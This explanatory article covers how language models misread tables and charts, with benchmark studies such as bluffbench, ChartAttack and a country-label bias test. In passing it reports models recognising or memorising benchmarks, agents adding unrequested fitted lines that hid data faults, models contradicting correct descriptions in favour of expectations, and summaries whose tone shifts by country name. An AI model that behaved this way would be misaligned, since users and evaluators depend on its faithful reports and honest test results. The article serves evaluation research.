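# How Language Models Misinterpret Data for Human Readers, and How to Test for It

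## What a generated takeaway claims, and what supports it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing which pieces of text tend to follow which, and it writes one small piece at a time. People now give these models tables, charts and study results and ask what the data mean. The answer is a takeaway, a sentence or short text that explains what the data mean and does more than repeat the values. A takeaway can contain several claims, each a single statement that someone could check.

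### Where models interpret data

Generated takeaways are common in business dashboards. In Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard software, an assistant called Copilot writes a narrative of a report page, and the user can ask for a different tone or emphasis. Microsoft's documentation notes that the narrative uses only the data on display, so figures on pages the user leaves out don't affect the text. Microsoft's *Copilot in Power BI tutorial* includes a sample request for an executive summary that tells senior managers how operational results differ between regions.

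When a user asks Copilot about the data behind a report, the model may first write a query, a short piece of code that selects data and performs calculations. Copilot then runs the query and sends the result back to the model to summarize, according to Microsoft's documentation. The answer therefore depends on both the query and the summary, and if the query is wrong, the summary can accurately describe the wrong number.

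Tableau, a competitor, divides the work differently in its product Pulse. Conventional statistical models calculate the values, and the language model turns the findings into prose. This removes one source of wrong numbers but doesn't determine which findings reach the reader. According to Salesforce, Tableau's parent company, Pulse selects them before the model writes anything, ranking findings by the most notable changes and passing on the top three.

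Health apps show the same kind of text to people who have no analyst to ask. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the service can explain lab results and interpret data from wearable devices, and gives "How's my cholesterol trending?" as a sample question. OpenAI opened the service to US users in July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), and it had reached Android phones by late November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026).

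Automatic chart captions are older, and they matter most to blind readers, who may have nothing to check the caption against. People also paste research papers into chatbots and ask for the main finding. Some give the whole analysis to an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps. The agent may choose the tables, write and run the analysis code, and deliver a report on an analysis that nobody has inspected.

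### Five kinds of claim

In an invented example, 400 pupils in one school district sat an exam. Half of them had tutoring beforehand, and the pupils chose whether to have it.

| | Passed | Did not pass | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored | 124 | 76 | 200 | 62% |
| Untutored | 108 | 92 | 200 | 54% |

A model could draw at least five kinds of claim from this table: descriptive, inferential, causal, contextual and advisory. The first three follow *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), which orders them by how much an analyst must assume.

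A **descriptive** takeaway states what the values are, as in "The pass rate was 8 percentage points higher among tutored pupils." The table is almost enough to support this claim, but a careful reader would still want to know what the district counted as tutoring (one session or twenty?) and whether the 400 include pupils who registered for the exam but didn't take it.

An **inferential** claim asserts that a pattern goes beyond chance and would hold in new data. Forecasts are inferential claims too. "Pupils in this district who take tutoring are more likely to pass" is a larger claim than the same statement in the past tense, because it also covers pupils who are not in the table. Such claims are harder to support because of sampling variation, the differences that arise because any set of data is only one of many that might have come up. Another 400 pupils would not pass at exactly 62%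 and 54%, even if the tutoring, the exam and the district stayed the same.

The p-value is one of two standard ways to describe how much sampling variation matters. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability that a chosen measure of the discrepancy would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. One of those assumptions is usually that there is no real difference. The p-value for the tutoring table is about 0.10, so if tutored and untutored pupils had the same chance of passing, a gap of 8 points or more in either direction would occur in about one comparison out of ten.

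Greenland and colleagues explain that the p-value calculation assumes chance alone was at work, so a p-value of 0.10 does not mean there is a 10% probability that chance produced the gap. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. In a big enough study, even a trivial difference will meet that threshold, so the label does not show whether a difference is large or important.

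The other tool is the confidence interval, a range of values that are fairly compatible with the data. The 95% interval for the gap between the two groups runs from about −2 to +18 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap, though any particular interval either contains it or does not. Because this interval includes zero, the table does not establish that tutored pupils in general do better. But the interval also includes 15 points, a gap large enough to matter to a head teacher, so the table does not establish that there is no difference either.

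With 800 pupils in each group and the same pass rates, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 13 points. The calculation would still assume that pupils' results are independent of each other, which is doubtful for classmates who share a teacher, and that nobody picked this exam out of several because it showed the biggest gap.

**Causal.** A causal claim is about what would happen to one thing if somebody changed another. A larger sample alone could not show that tutoring raised the pass rate, because pupils chose whether to sign up. Those who did may have been more motivated, and motivated pupils tend to pass anyway. Motivation would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences two others and so makes them move together. If it was mostly struggling pupils who signed up, the 8-point gap would instead understate how much tutoring helped them.

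*Whose line is it anyway?*, Humpherson's post for the UK's statistics regulator, describes a British court case about this problem. The UK Health Security Agency published counts of COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths by vaccination status. It warned that the raw figures could not show how well the vaccines worked, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people differed in risk, behaviour and testing. A GB News programme compared the groups anyway. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, intervened, and the High Court upheld its right to do so.

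The best further evidence for the tutoring claim would come from assigning places by lottery, because chance would then spread motivated pupils across both groups. Without a lottery, the district could compare pupils with similar earlier grades, but this deals only with the differences that somebody recorded. Even a lottery would not support every causal claim about the programme. If the district ran one and then reported that pupils who attended more sessions did better, that comparison would not be randomised, because pupils still decided how often to attend. Leek and Peng (2015) use the term "causal creep" for giving a randomised trial's secondary analyses the same weight as its main analysis, which does support a causal conclusion. They consider mistaking the type of question the most frequent failure in data analysis, and reading an inferential result as a causal one is among their standard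 examples.

**Contextual.** "The gap reflects the practice papers that tutors introduced this spring" adds information that is not in the table. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, put this kind of content at the top of the four levels they found in written descriptions of charts. The lower three levels cover how the chart is built, its statistics, and its visible trends. *Why More Text is (Often) Better* (2022) uses the same four levels and includes the sample annotation "Changes in administrative policy caused spikes in immigration." A line chart of immigration over time can show the spikes, but not the policy changes or whether they caused the spikes.

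The practice-paper claim needs the same support as the causal claim, plus a record that tutors introduced the papers and a way to separate the papers' effect from that of the rest of the tutoring. A contextual claim that compares the district's pass rate with a national one needs only a reliable source and a comparable exam, which is less than a causal claim needs. Contextual claims therefore rank fourth only when they offer an explanation. In either case, the outside fact may come from the model's training, and a reader who has only the table cannot check it.

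An **advisory** takeaway recommends an action, such as "The district should offer tutoring to every pupil." This recommendation depends on a causal claim, whether tutoring would work as well for pupils who did not volunteer, what it would cost, what else the money could buy, and what the district values. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *A new definition* illustrates the role of values with an imaginary finding that pink sticky notes raise staff turnover. Somebody who thinks turnover is bad will stop buying them, while somebody who thinks a healthy office needs turnover will order more. (The regulator uses "descriptive" more broadly than it is used above, to cover every statement about what is the case, including causal ones.) Greenland and colleagues similarly argue that statistical tests should never be the only input to a decision.

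### Variation in the model's own output

Two people who give a model the same table and the same question can get different takeaways. This run-to-run variation occurs because the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text at each step, and the software normally picks one partly at random. An early difference can change everything after it. For example, one run might begin "Tutored pupils passed more often" and another "Tutoring improved", but only the second wording makes a causal claim.

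A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable piece every time, which greatly reduces variation but doesn't eliminate it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, explains that differences persist where two options are almost equally probable, and that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0. Identical answers also don't always show that a model is consistent. According to Microsoft, Copilot in some situations stores a prompt for 48 hours and returns the same result when somebody repeats it.

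Run-to-run variation is easy to confuse with sampling variation. Sampling variation comes from which pupils are in the sample, and only adding more pupils can reduce it. Asking a model the same question twenty times produces twenty readings of the same 400 exam results. Even if all twenty agree that tutoring works, they add no evidence about tutoring.

### Three ways a takeaway misleads

The most obvious fault is a false claim. For example, a reader can see that "Most untutored pupils failed" is wrong by checking the table row, which shows that 54% of them passed.

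A takeaway can also state a true claim too strongly. "Tutored pupils passed more often" is true of these 400, but the table doesn't support "tutoring works", or "tutored pupils do better" as a general rule. Tutoring may well have helped, so the stronger claims could be true, and comparing them with the numbers will not show that they lack support. A reviewer has to know how the pupils came to be in their groups. The Office for Statistics Regulation gives an example in which interest rates fell between March and April but stayed above their level at the start of the year. Saying that rates fell between those months is correct, and calling them the lowest ever is plainly wrong. "Interest rates are falling" lies in between, because it is based on a single month's change.

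The hardest fault to catch is a set of true claims selected or worded so that the whole misleads. For example, a takeaway might read: "Tutored pupils were 15% more likely to pass than their classmates, and their failure rate was 17% lower." Both figures are correct (a 62% pass rate is 15% higher than 54%, and a 38% failure rate is 17% lower than 46%). But relative percentages make an 8-point gap sound bigger, and the second figure only restates the same gap in terms of failures. The takeaway also omits the uncertainty and the fact that pupils chose their own group. Most readers would conclude that tutoring has been shown to work. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Misleadingness* (2021) lists several of these problems among its risk factors, including a selective choice of data points or metric, and language that does not fully represent the statistics.

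Wording can mislead even without any selection of figures. In late 2023 the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, said that debt was falling. He had some basis for this, since a revision to GDP had lowered the debt ratio in the most recent months and official forecasts showed it falling later in the decade. But the regulator judged that an ordinary listener would have understood either that debt was already falling or that government decisions had reduced it, and neither was true.

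The regulator's current definition of a misleading use covers an accurate statement that conveys something the wider evidence would not support. This includes both overstatement and selection. When the writer is a language model, it helps to separate the two because they need different fixes. A weaker verb will fix "Tutoring improved results". The takeaway with the two percentages has no wrong verb, and fixing it means restoring the missing facts. Nobody has to establish intent in either case. The regulator dropped intent as a test for human speakers because it found intent too difficult and subjective to judge.

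## Reading values from tables and charts and choosing which to report

A model has to read the right values from a table before it can explain what they mean. With the tutoring table, a model might cite the wrong cell and write that 76 tutored pupils passed, when 76 is the number who did not. It might leave out a row, or give an average mark that appears nowhere in the data. If the district's file also had a row for all pupils, a model that added up the "Passed" column would count everyone twice and report 464 passes instead of 232. The overall pass rate would still be 58%, because the mistake doubles both passes and pupils, so a reader could easily miss it.

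### Miscopied and missing values

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "data referencing error" for a response that cites a value or label that doesn't match the table, including an invented one, or omits part of the table that the answer needs. Models make these errors even when they have understood the table's layout.

Nine small and mid-sized models answered questions about Wikipedia tables. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a stronger model, checked each response against the table and the correct answer. Its judgements were about 93% accurate in a manual inspection. The share of responses with at least one data referencing error ranged from 5.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Among the three Qwen3 models, the rate fell with size, from 35.5% for the smallest to 14.0% for the largest. None of the nine was a leading model, so error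 rates are probably lower in the systems most people now use.

The table's text format made only a modest difference. The same Qwen3 model erred in 14.0% of responses when the table was in JSON, 14.3% when it was in Markdown and 17.5% when it was in CSV. Subject matter made a larger difference, and the error rate rose to 33.6% on questions about financial data.

Telling the model to use only the table, omit nothing and match every cited value exactly lowered the error rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%, and the share of correct final answers hardly changed. Some of the models reviewed their own reasoning as they went, but that wasn't enough either. Once such a model had miscopied a value, it often repeated the mistake, relying more on its own earlier text than on the table.

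Asking the model to try again worked better. Yang and colleagues trained a small checking model to spot these errors without seeing the correct answers, and had the original model rewrite any passage the checker rejected. This cut the Qwen3 model's error rate from 14.0% to 10.1%, and a weaker model's from 46.0% to 30.6%. The models themselves had not changed, so they were often able to read values they had got wrong the first time.

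A response can reach the correct final answer despite an earlier error. Of the Qwen3 model's responses that contained a data referencing error, 47% still ended in the right answer. A test that marks only final answers would pass all of these responses. Someone reading a takeaway also sees the supporting figures and may copy a wrong one into a report.

### Misleading charts

A chart adds a step, because the model has to turn positions, lengths and colours back into numbers. Some designs make this harder without changing any data:

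- **Truncated axis.** If a bar chart of the two pass rates starts at 50%, the tutored bar is three times as tall as the untutored one, although 62% is only 15% higher than 54%.
- **Inverted axis.** High values sit at the bottom, so a rising pass rate looks like a fall.
- **Dual axes.** Two quantities, such as tutoring hours and pass rates, each have their own scale. A suitable choice of scales can make almost any two lines appear to move together.
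- **Inappropriate stacking.** Each segment sits on top of another, so a reader has to subtract to find its value. In a stacked bar of the 200 tutored pupils, the 76 who did not pass run from 124 to 200.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of misleading chart designs in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*. They drew 800 charts from real data and made a misleading version of each by changing one design feature. Ten models answered the same question about both versions, choosing from seven ordered options, for example from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". The score is how many options further from the truth a model's answer is with the misleading chart than with the faithful one. Models misread ordinary charts too, so subtracting that baseline isolates the error that the distortion adds.

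Inverted axes increased errors the most. They moved GPT-4o's answers an average of 2.0 options further from the truth, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.2, and those of the six open models by between 2.0 and 2.6. Two options is the distance from a moderate increase to no clear trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers moved by only 0.2. Truncated axes added at most 0.7 for any model, and dual axes at most 0.25.

In the first version of this experiment, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), inverted axes shifted the answers of all ten models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the inversion in 79 of 100 charts, but none of the open models ever did. The finding about inverted axes has therefore held up across two sets of models. However, stretching or squashing a line chart to make its slope look steeper or flatter significantly affected nine of the ten models in 2025 and only one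 in 2026.

*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 19 models answered questions about bar and line charts. Misleading designs lowered average accuracy by 17.2 percentage points on the main set of charts and by about 12 points on two other sets. Inappropriate stacking lowered accuracy by 41.5 points on the main set and by 17 to 21 points on the others. Inverted axes lowered it by 19.4 points on the main set. Dual axes again had little effect, lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. Truncated axes had a clear effect on the main set but only a modest one on the others. All these drops may be overestimates, because the researchers kept only questions for which at least one misleading version of the chart had already misled at least two of three older models.

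Newer models are still vulnerable to misleading charts. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen agents 140 tasks in a web browser. In each task the agent opened a dashboard, looked at a chart and submitted a decision, such as which region should get priority. The agents succeeded 77% of the time with clean charts and 43% with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with misleading charts, but its success rate still dropped from 85% to 54%. GPT-5.6's dropped from 84% to 51%. Not all of these failures come from misread axes, since some of the charts mislead by showing only a selected period or group.

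In 689 cases an agent succeeded with the clean chart but failed with the misleading one, and in 616 of those it took the action that the distortion favoured. This is worse for users than random error, because taking the majority answer from several agents would not remove a mistake they share.

A general warning about misleading charts raised the success rate of six agents from 40.8% to only 45.6%. Writing out the values seems more promising. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, then listed surface water at 41.2% and groundwater at 29.8%, and corrected its choice. Mahbub and colleagues tested this approach systematically by having models write down a chart's data and axis settings, then answer using both the notes and the image. The added error fell from 0.50 to 0.26 options for GPT-4o and from 0.10 to 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rose slightly for two of the ten models.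 The researchers traced failures in one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to recording wrong values in the notes and to ignoring notes that were correct. Even with the notes, GPT-4o's answers were 1.35 options further off when the axis was inverted.

A model's output varies from run to run, so one correct reading of a chart is weak evidence that a dashboard with daily model-written summaries will be reliable. A model can also mistakenly describe the expected pattern instead of the one shown, and a test called bluffbench checks for this error.

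### What code fixes and what it leaves

When the raw data are available, the model can write code to analyse them instead of reading the chart. An inverted axis then has no effect, and a program that adds up a column does not skip a row. Code that divides 124 by 200 and 108 by 200 gives the same two pass rates every time. But the results still depend on which table and rows the model selects and how it interprets the entries.

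*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) tested these decisions on 178 datasets from government websites, averaging about 210,000 rows each. Models wrote code to answer 211 sets of questions, many of them in several parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, getting every part right in 39% of the sets when using software that returned error messages and let it revise its code. The marking was strict, since text answers had to match exactly.

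The researchers sorted Gemini's wrong answers by cause. The six causes below account for about four-fifths of them.

| Cause | Share of wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing filter | 32.4% | Adding the rows for "male", "female" and "total" |
| Faulty conversion | 23.2% | Misreading dates that put the day first |
| Error carried over | 8.7% | Building on a wrong answer to an earlier part |
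| Faulty chart | 6.8% | Drawing a timeline for the wrong period |
| Wrong table | 4.3% | Using the table for another year |
| Misread documentation | 3.9% | Misapplying the file that explains the columns |

Double-counting totals and subgroups is thus a standard example of the largest category. Using code doesn't prevent it, because adding every row is a valid calculation and produces no error message. These shares describe one model and might differ for another.

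The way the data is presented to the model before it writes any code also affects its score. Showing Gemini up to 200 rows instead of the first ten lowered its score from 31% to 28%, while a compact summary of each column raised it to 36%. The programming language made a larger difference. On the questions with text answers, Gemini got 55% right in Python and 24% in SQL, the usual language for database queries. The SQL queries more often contained syntax errors or used the wrong columns. These results are a reason to be cautious with any assistant that starts by writing a database query.

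Real data also contain mistakes. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 154 tables with planted faults, such as missing values, outliers and inconsistent formats. The models answered questions about three versions of each table: one with the faults left in, one with the relevant faults marked, and one with those faults repaired. When the models could run code, they scored 39 to 59 points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. Marking the faults made little difference.

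So finding a fault doesn't settle how the model should handle it. Suppose the district's file gives one pupil a mark of 540 in an exam with a maximum of 100. Someone has to decide whether the mark can be corrected from other columns or the pupil should be left out. Code can apply either decision to a million rows, but it can't determine which one is right.

Models are also unreliable at finding the faults, and their success depends on the order of the rows, which should be irrelevant. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found every relevant faulty row in 61% of cases when those rows were near the end of the table, but in only 44% when they were near the start. The pattern was weaker with code but did not disappear. Zhang and colleagues had a model inspect five shuffled copies of each table, pooled the suspected faults, and gave the model explicit rules for when to correct a value and when to drop a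 row. This raised accuracy by 4 to 19 points across five models compared with ordinary use of code, but required extra model runs.

### Choosing what to report

Even a small table supports far more true statements than a takeaway can include. Tableau's Pulse uses conventional software to choose which ones to report, but a model asked to describe a chart has to make that choice too.

*How Aligned are Human Chart Takeaways and LLM Predictions?* (Huichen Will Wang, Jane Hoffswell and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of models with human readers, used bar charts in four layouts because the arrangement of the bars influences which ones people compare. The models often made different kinds of comparison from people and struggled to write takeaways that were both accurate and varied. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since models have become much more accurate.

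A newer test, *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), separates accuracy from selection. The researchers asked seven models to describe 896 complex charts from research papers, using at least 150 words per chart. They split each description into single points and scored them, largely with the help of other models. About 5% of the points in GPT-5.4's descriptions were wrong, compared with 27% for Llama 4 Scout. Typical mistakes were matching a colour to the wrong category and misjudging the height of an unlabelled bar.

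The models did much worse at choosing what to report. A coverage score from 0 to 1 measures how much a model's points overlap with those in a reference description, and it penalizes both missed and extra points. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.34. On a separate five-point rating of how well the descriptions put the most important findings first, the models scored between 1.7 and 3.3.

Wang and colleagues found that models wrote too much about how the chart was built. The models also tended to pick whatever stood out visually, such as the darkest cells of a heatmap, without checking whether it was the main finding. In a chart of pass rates by school, the tallest bar might belong to a school where only six pupils sat the exam. A small drop at a large school that had just ended its tutoring could matter much more but be much harder to see.

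The low coverage scores partly reflect disagreement about what matters. Models drafted the reference descriptions using text from the original papers, and people then corrected them. When the researchers instead used 43 descriptions by the charts' own authors, coverage fell further. But those authors also wrote more about the basic construction of the charts and stressed the advantages of their own methods, so their choices aren't a neutral standard either. The instructions were also to write a description, not to identify the most important finding. The prioritisation ratings are better evidence of a weakness because they closely matched human experts' ratings.

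Analysing the raw data with code does not solve this problem. Hasegawa and colleagues also let agents explore six government datasets without giving them a question, then compared their findings with those in the official reports. The agents usually found the right topic but less often made the same central argument. None of the sampled findings scored 3 out of 5 or higher for matching the report's specific figures. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because an agent can find something true that the report left out. But a reader who relied on the agent would often have missed the conclusion that the specialists who wrote the report considered most important.

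## When a model reports what it expects instead of what the data show

A model can have the right numbers and still describe the wrong pattern. Suppose the tutoring results had been reversed, with 54% of tutored pupils passing and 62% of untutored pupils. A model might still write that tutored pupils did better, because most writing about tutoring says it helps.

In statistics, a prior is what someone believed before seeing the data. A language model's prior comes from its training, so when it describes a table, both the column names and the values influence what it writes. "Expects" is shorthand for this learned tendency.

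### How names compete with numbers

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of variable names from that of the numbers. They used 25 tasks based on known formulas, such as how far a beam bends under a load. A beam's depth affects bending much more than its width does. But depth and width were equal in all five examples given to the models, so the models could not tell from the numbers which mattered more. They then had to predict how far beams with unequal depth and width would bend.

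The predictions favoured neither side when the names were neutral, but mostly followed the formula when the real names were used. When the researchers swapped the two real names, the predictions usually moved towards the opposite relationship.

Ma and colleagues then replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. They scored the predictions from +1 (following the names) to −1 (following the contradicting examples). When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24. The same examples with neutral names scored −0.86, so the original names prevented much of the shift towards the evidence. In a task about soil strength, the predictions still followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. With 20 examples, the influence of the names fell towards zero as more examples contradicted them.

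Names influence some models much more than others. On a scale from 0, where names have no effect, to 1, where the model ignores the examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81. So two models could draw different conclusions from the same small table without either misreading a number.

### bluffbench

The bluffbench test measures how well models describe plots, a more familiar task than the prediction tasks above. Simon Couch and Sara Altman, who work at the data-analysis software company Posit, built it after noticing that the models in Posit's products misdescribed surprising plots. They introduced it in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025).

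One test case uses mtcars, a table of car models that comes with the programming language R and appears in many tutorials. In the real data, more powerful cars get fewer miles per gallon. Before each test, the researchers secretly replaced every car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus the original figure. This reverses the pattern, so the plot shows fuel efficiency rising with horsepower. The model writes the code for the plot, receives the image and describes it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that efficiency fell as horsepower rose.

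The complete test has three conditions. The first scores below are for those three models.

| Condition | Example | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar dataset, secretly altered | Horsepower and fuel efficiency in mtcars | About 10% or lower |
| Synthetic data with suggestive names | Weekly study hours and exam scores | 50–65% |
| Generic names | Columns called x and y | 67–85% |

Exam scores in the synthetic study-hours sample have essentially no correlation with study time, except that pupils who studied for about 20 to 25 hours a week did far better than everyone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly mentioned this cluster, but wrongly added that more study went with slightly better scores on average. An analyst would want to know whether the cluster was a data error or the result of, say, an assisted study programme that ran for those hours.

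The generic condition is a control, since models that couldn't read scatterplots would fail there too. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) reports control scores of 92% for Claude Opus 4.5, 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% for GPT-5.2. Yet none of these models ever identified that larger diamonds had become cheaper in an altered version of a well-known diamond dataset.

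### Fixes that failed, and models that improved

Altman and Couch tried several ways to make the models report what was on the plot:

- **A memo.** The model first described only the visual pattern, ignoring the axis labels and anything it knew about the subject, and then wrote its answer.
- **Extended thinking.** The model also had room to reason before answering.
- **A second model.** A separate copy, with no access to the conversation, described the plot and passed its description to the main model.
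- **A prewritten opening.** The researchers put the second model's description at the start of the main model's own answer.

The memo raised accuracy to 92% when the names were suggestive. None of the first three methods improved accuracy on the altered datasets. The second model usually described the plot well, but the main model's answers questioned or ignored the description. In the diamond example, the main model received a correct description of the falling line and still reported a rise. The prewritten opening raised the score, but mostly because the scorer gave credit for the researchers' text, which the main model went on to contradict.

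Newer models did much better without any of these fixes. In Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, the best score on the altered datasets rises as follows:

| Model | Released | Correct on altered datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
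| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The first version had only 11 altered datasets, with three runs of each, so each answer was worth about 3 percentage points and small gaps between models mean little. The rise from 9% to 73% is far too large to come from the small number of runs. Claude Fable 5's score may be too low, because most of its failures came from samples that triggered its biology safeguard, which passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

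Couch and Altman think any human data scientist would score close to 100%, although they report no human test. They also warn that newer models might do well on bluffbench because they saw it in their training data or recognise it as a test. Their next experiments made this explanation less likely, because the same kind of trick broadly failed to fool current models in longer, more realistic sessions.

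The most accurate model may be too expensive to run for every analysis. The surrounding instructions can affect accuracy too. On the samples with suggestive names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher inside Posit's assistant than in the bare test, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did about equally well in both.

Expectation also accounts for only some of the errors that models make when data change. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) redrew charts from three existing tests with new data, keeping the question and chart type the same. When commercial models had answered the original correctly, they got 57.9% of the new versions right on the hardest set. They repeated their old answer, now wrong, in 9.4% of cases and gave a new wrong answer in 32.7%.

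Some of the repeated answers seem to come from memory. In a chart of how people spend their time, "Watching TV" was originally the longest-running time waster. After the data changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer, with reasoning that fitted the original chart better than the new one. But a model can also repeat an answer because it misreads the new chart, especially when the two charts look similar, so the 9.4% figure doesn't reliably measure how often models answer from memory. New wrong answers made up a larger share, which suggests that many failures have more to do with reading the chart than with recalling an old one.

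### Subtle faults in realistic sessions

In July 2026 Posit published a successor, bluffbench2, which tests whether an agent notices something odd during routine work. The agent can run R code. The user first makes a few unrelated requests, such as summarising a column, and then asks for a plot of data that is partly faulty. Some messages contain irrelevant automatic reminders, as they would in a real coding assistant.

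The faults are ones that occur in practice, such as a sensor stuck on one value, a merge of two tables that matches the wrong rows, or two sites recording the same quantity in different units. In one example, a plot of body mass index against cholesterol looks normal except for about 30 points that lie exactly on a straight line, because someone filled in missing cholesterol values for one study site with estimates from a formula.

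An agent gets a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted, and half a point for mentioning it only after a question such as "what do you see in the plot?" Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16% each. No OpenAI model scored above 10%.

Posit cautions against concluding that models can't read plots, because the faults are faint and models usually report slightly more obvious ones. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently caught the fault in an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, which had about 50 points on the line instead of 30. For the same reason, Posit thinks the models mostly fail to detect the faint faults, rather than detecting them and not reporting them. The test therefore measures something different from bluffbench, where the reversed pattern filled the whole plot. It also sets a higher standard, since its makers think only an attentive analyst would do well.

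The agents sometimes made their task harder by adding an unrequested fitted line, a straight line that summarises the overall trend. Altman and Couch (2026), in *AI Newsletter*, compared plots with and without such a line. Claude Fable 5 detected about a quarter of the faults without the line and none with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from about a quarter to under a tenth, and nearly every other model also did worse with the line.

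A fitted line could plausibly have this effect, because it draws attention to the general trend and, in the cholesterol example, could cover the points that reveal the fault. But the models chose when to add a line, and they may have done so more often on plots whose faults were already hard to see. A firmer test would have each model describe the same plots with and without the line. Plotting the raw data first is good practice in any case.

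No bluffbench2 scores appear to be public for models released since then. Surge AI's *Chartography* includes later models and tests them on specialised charts, such as the survival curves in medical papers. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. These scores show that professional charts remain difficult, but the test doesn't measure whether models report what they expect instead of what the data show.

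### The same chart with a different country's name

Both versions of bluffbench have a correct answer. A model's expectations can also change the tone of a summary without making any single statement wrong.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, took 100 charts on subjects such as unemployment and health, and removed every country name from the images. A quarter of the charts showed an improvement, a quarter a decline, a quarter little change and a quarter large fluctuations. The researchers then told each model that the chart described a particular country and asked for a summary and an opinion. They repeated this for 60 countries, 20 each from high-, middle- and low-income groups. Only the name in the request changed. (A test that shows a model the same numbers under different names is called a label-swap test, and an experiment with drink brands, covered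 in the section on causation, uses one too.)

Six models wrote 36,000 responses. Two other models rated how positive each response was, from 1 to 10, and their ratings closely matched those of three people on a sample of 150 responses. The researchers compared the ratings for every pair of countries across all 100 charts and counted the pairs with a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Pairs of countries with a significant difference | After the mitigation prompt |
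|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% | 24.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 28.3% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.6% | 20.6% |

If names made no difference, about 5% of pairs would still reach the threshold by chance, and every model was well above that. The percentages show how many pairs differed but not by how much, and a consistent gap of half a point could be enough to make a pair significant. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3.5-Vision rated richer groups of countries more favourably in every comparison, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL showed no significant difference between income groups.

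Mahbub and colleagues examined 35 charts on which GPT-4o-mini's ratings diverged strongly. Switzerland and South Sudan had the largest average gap. The summaries for Switzerland used mostly positive phrases, while those for South Sudan included "ongoing crisis" and "elevated death rate". For one chart with large fluctuations, the summary for Switzerland emphasized the overall trend and called it progress, while the summary for South Sudan emphasized the fluctuations and described a crisis. The trend and the fluctuations were both in the chart, so checking each sentence against the data would not reveal the problem.

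The mitigation prompt added a sentence saying that the country was working hard to improve in the area the chart measured. This reduced the number of differing pairs for four models and increased it for two. The added sentence is also an odd way to correct a takeaway, because the chart doesn't support it. It may offset a negative tone without making the model rely more on the data.

All six models are now out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also asked for an opinion, and someone who asks what a chart means for South Sudan may reasonably want an answer that takes account of the country's circumstances. The experiment therefore shows that names changed the tone, but not how much of the change was unjustified.

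### When prior knowledge is legitimate evidence

That doubt applies more widely, because good analysts use what they know, and a reader may be better off with a model that does the same. Even the mtcars answers, which misdescribed the plot, have a defence, since more powerful cars do tend to use more fuel.

The best evidence for this view comes from Ma and colleagues, who also had five models predict values in 20 real datasets from fields including engineering, chemistry and medicine. They measured accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Correct variable names, which let the models use background knowledge, raised the median R² by 0.343 when the models had only five examples, but by just 0.04 when they had 100.

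The names also had to match the data. Attaching the right set of names to the wrong columns removed most of the gain, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse than no names. A model that relies on column names may therefore misread a file with two columns swapped, one of the faults in bluffbench2.

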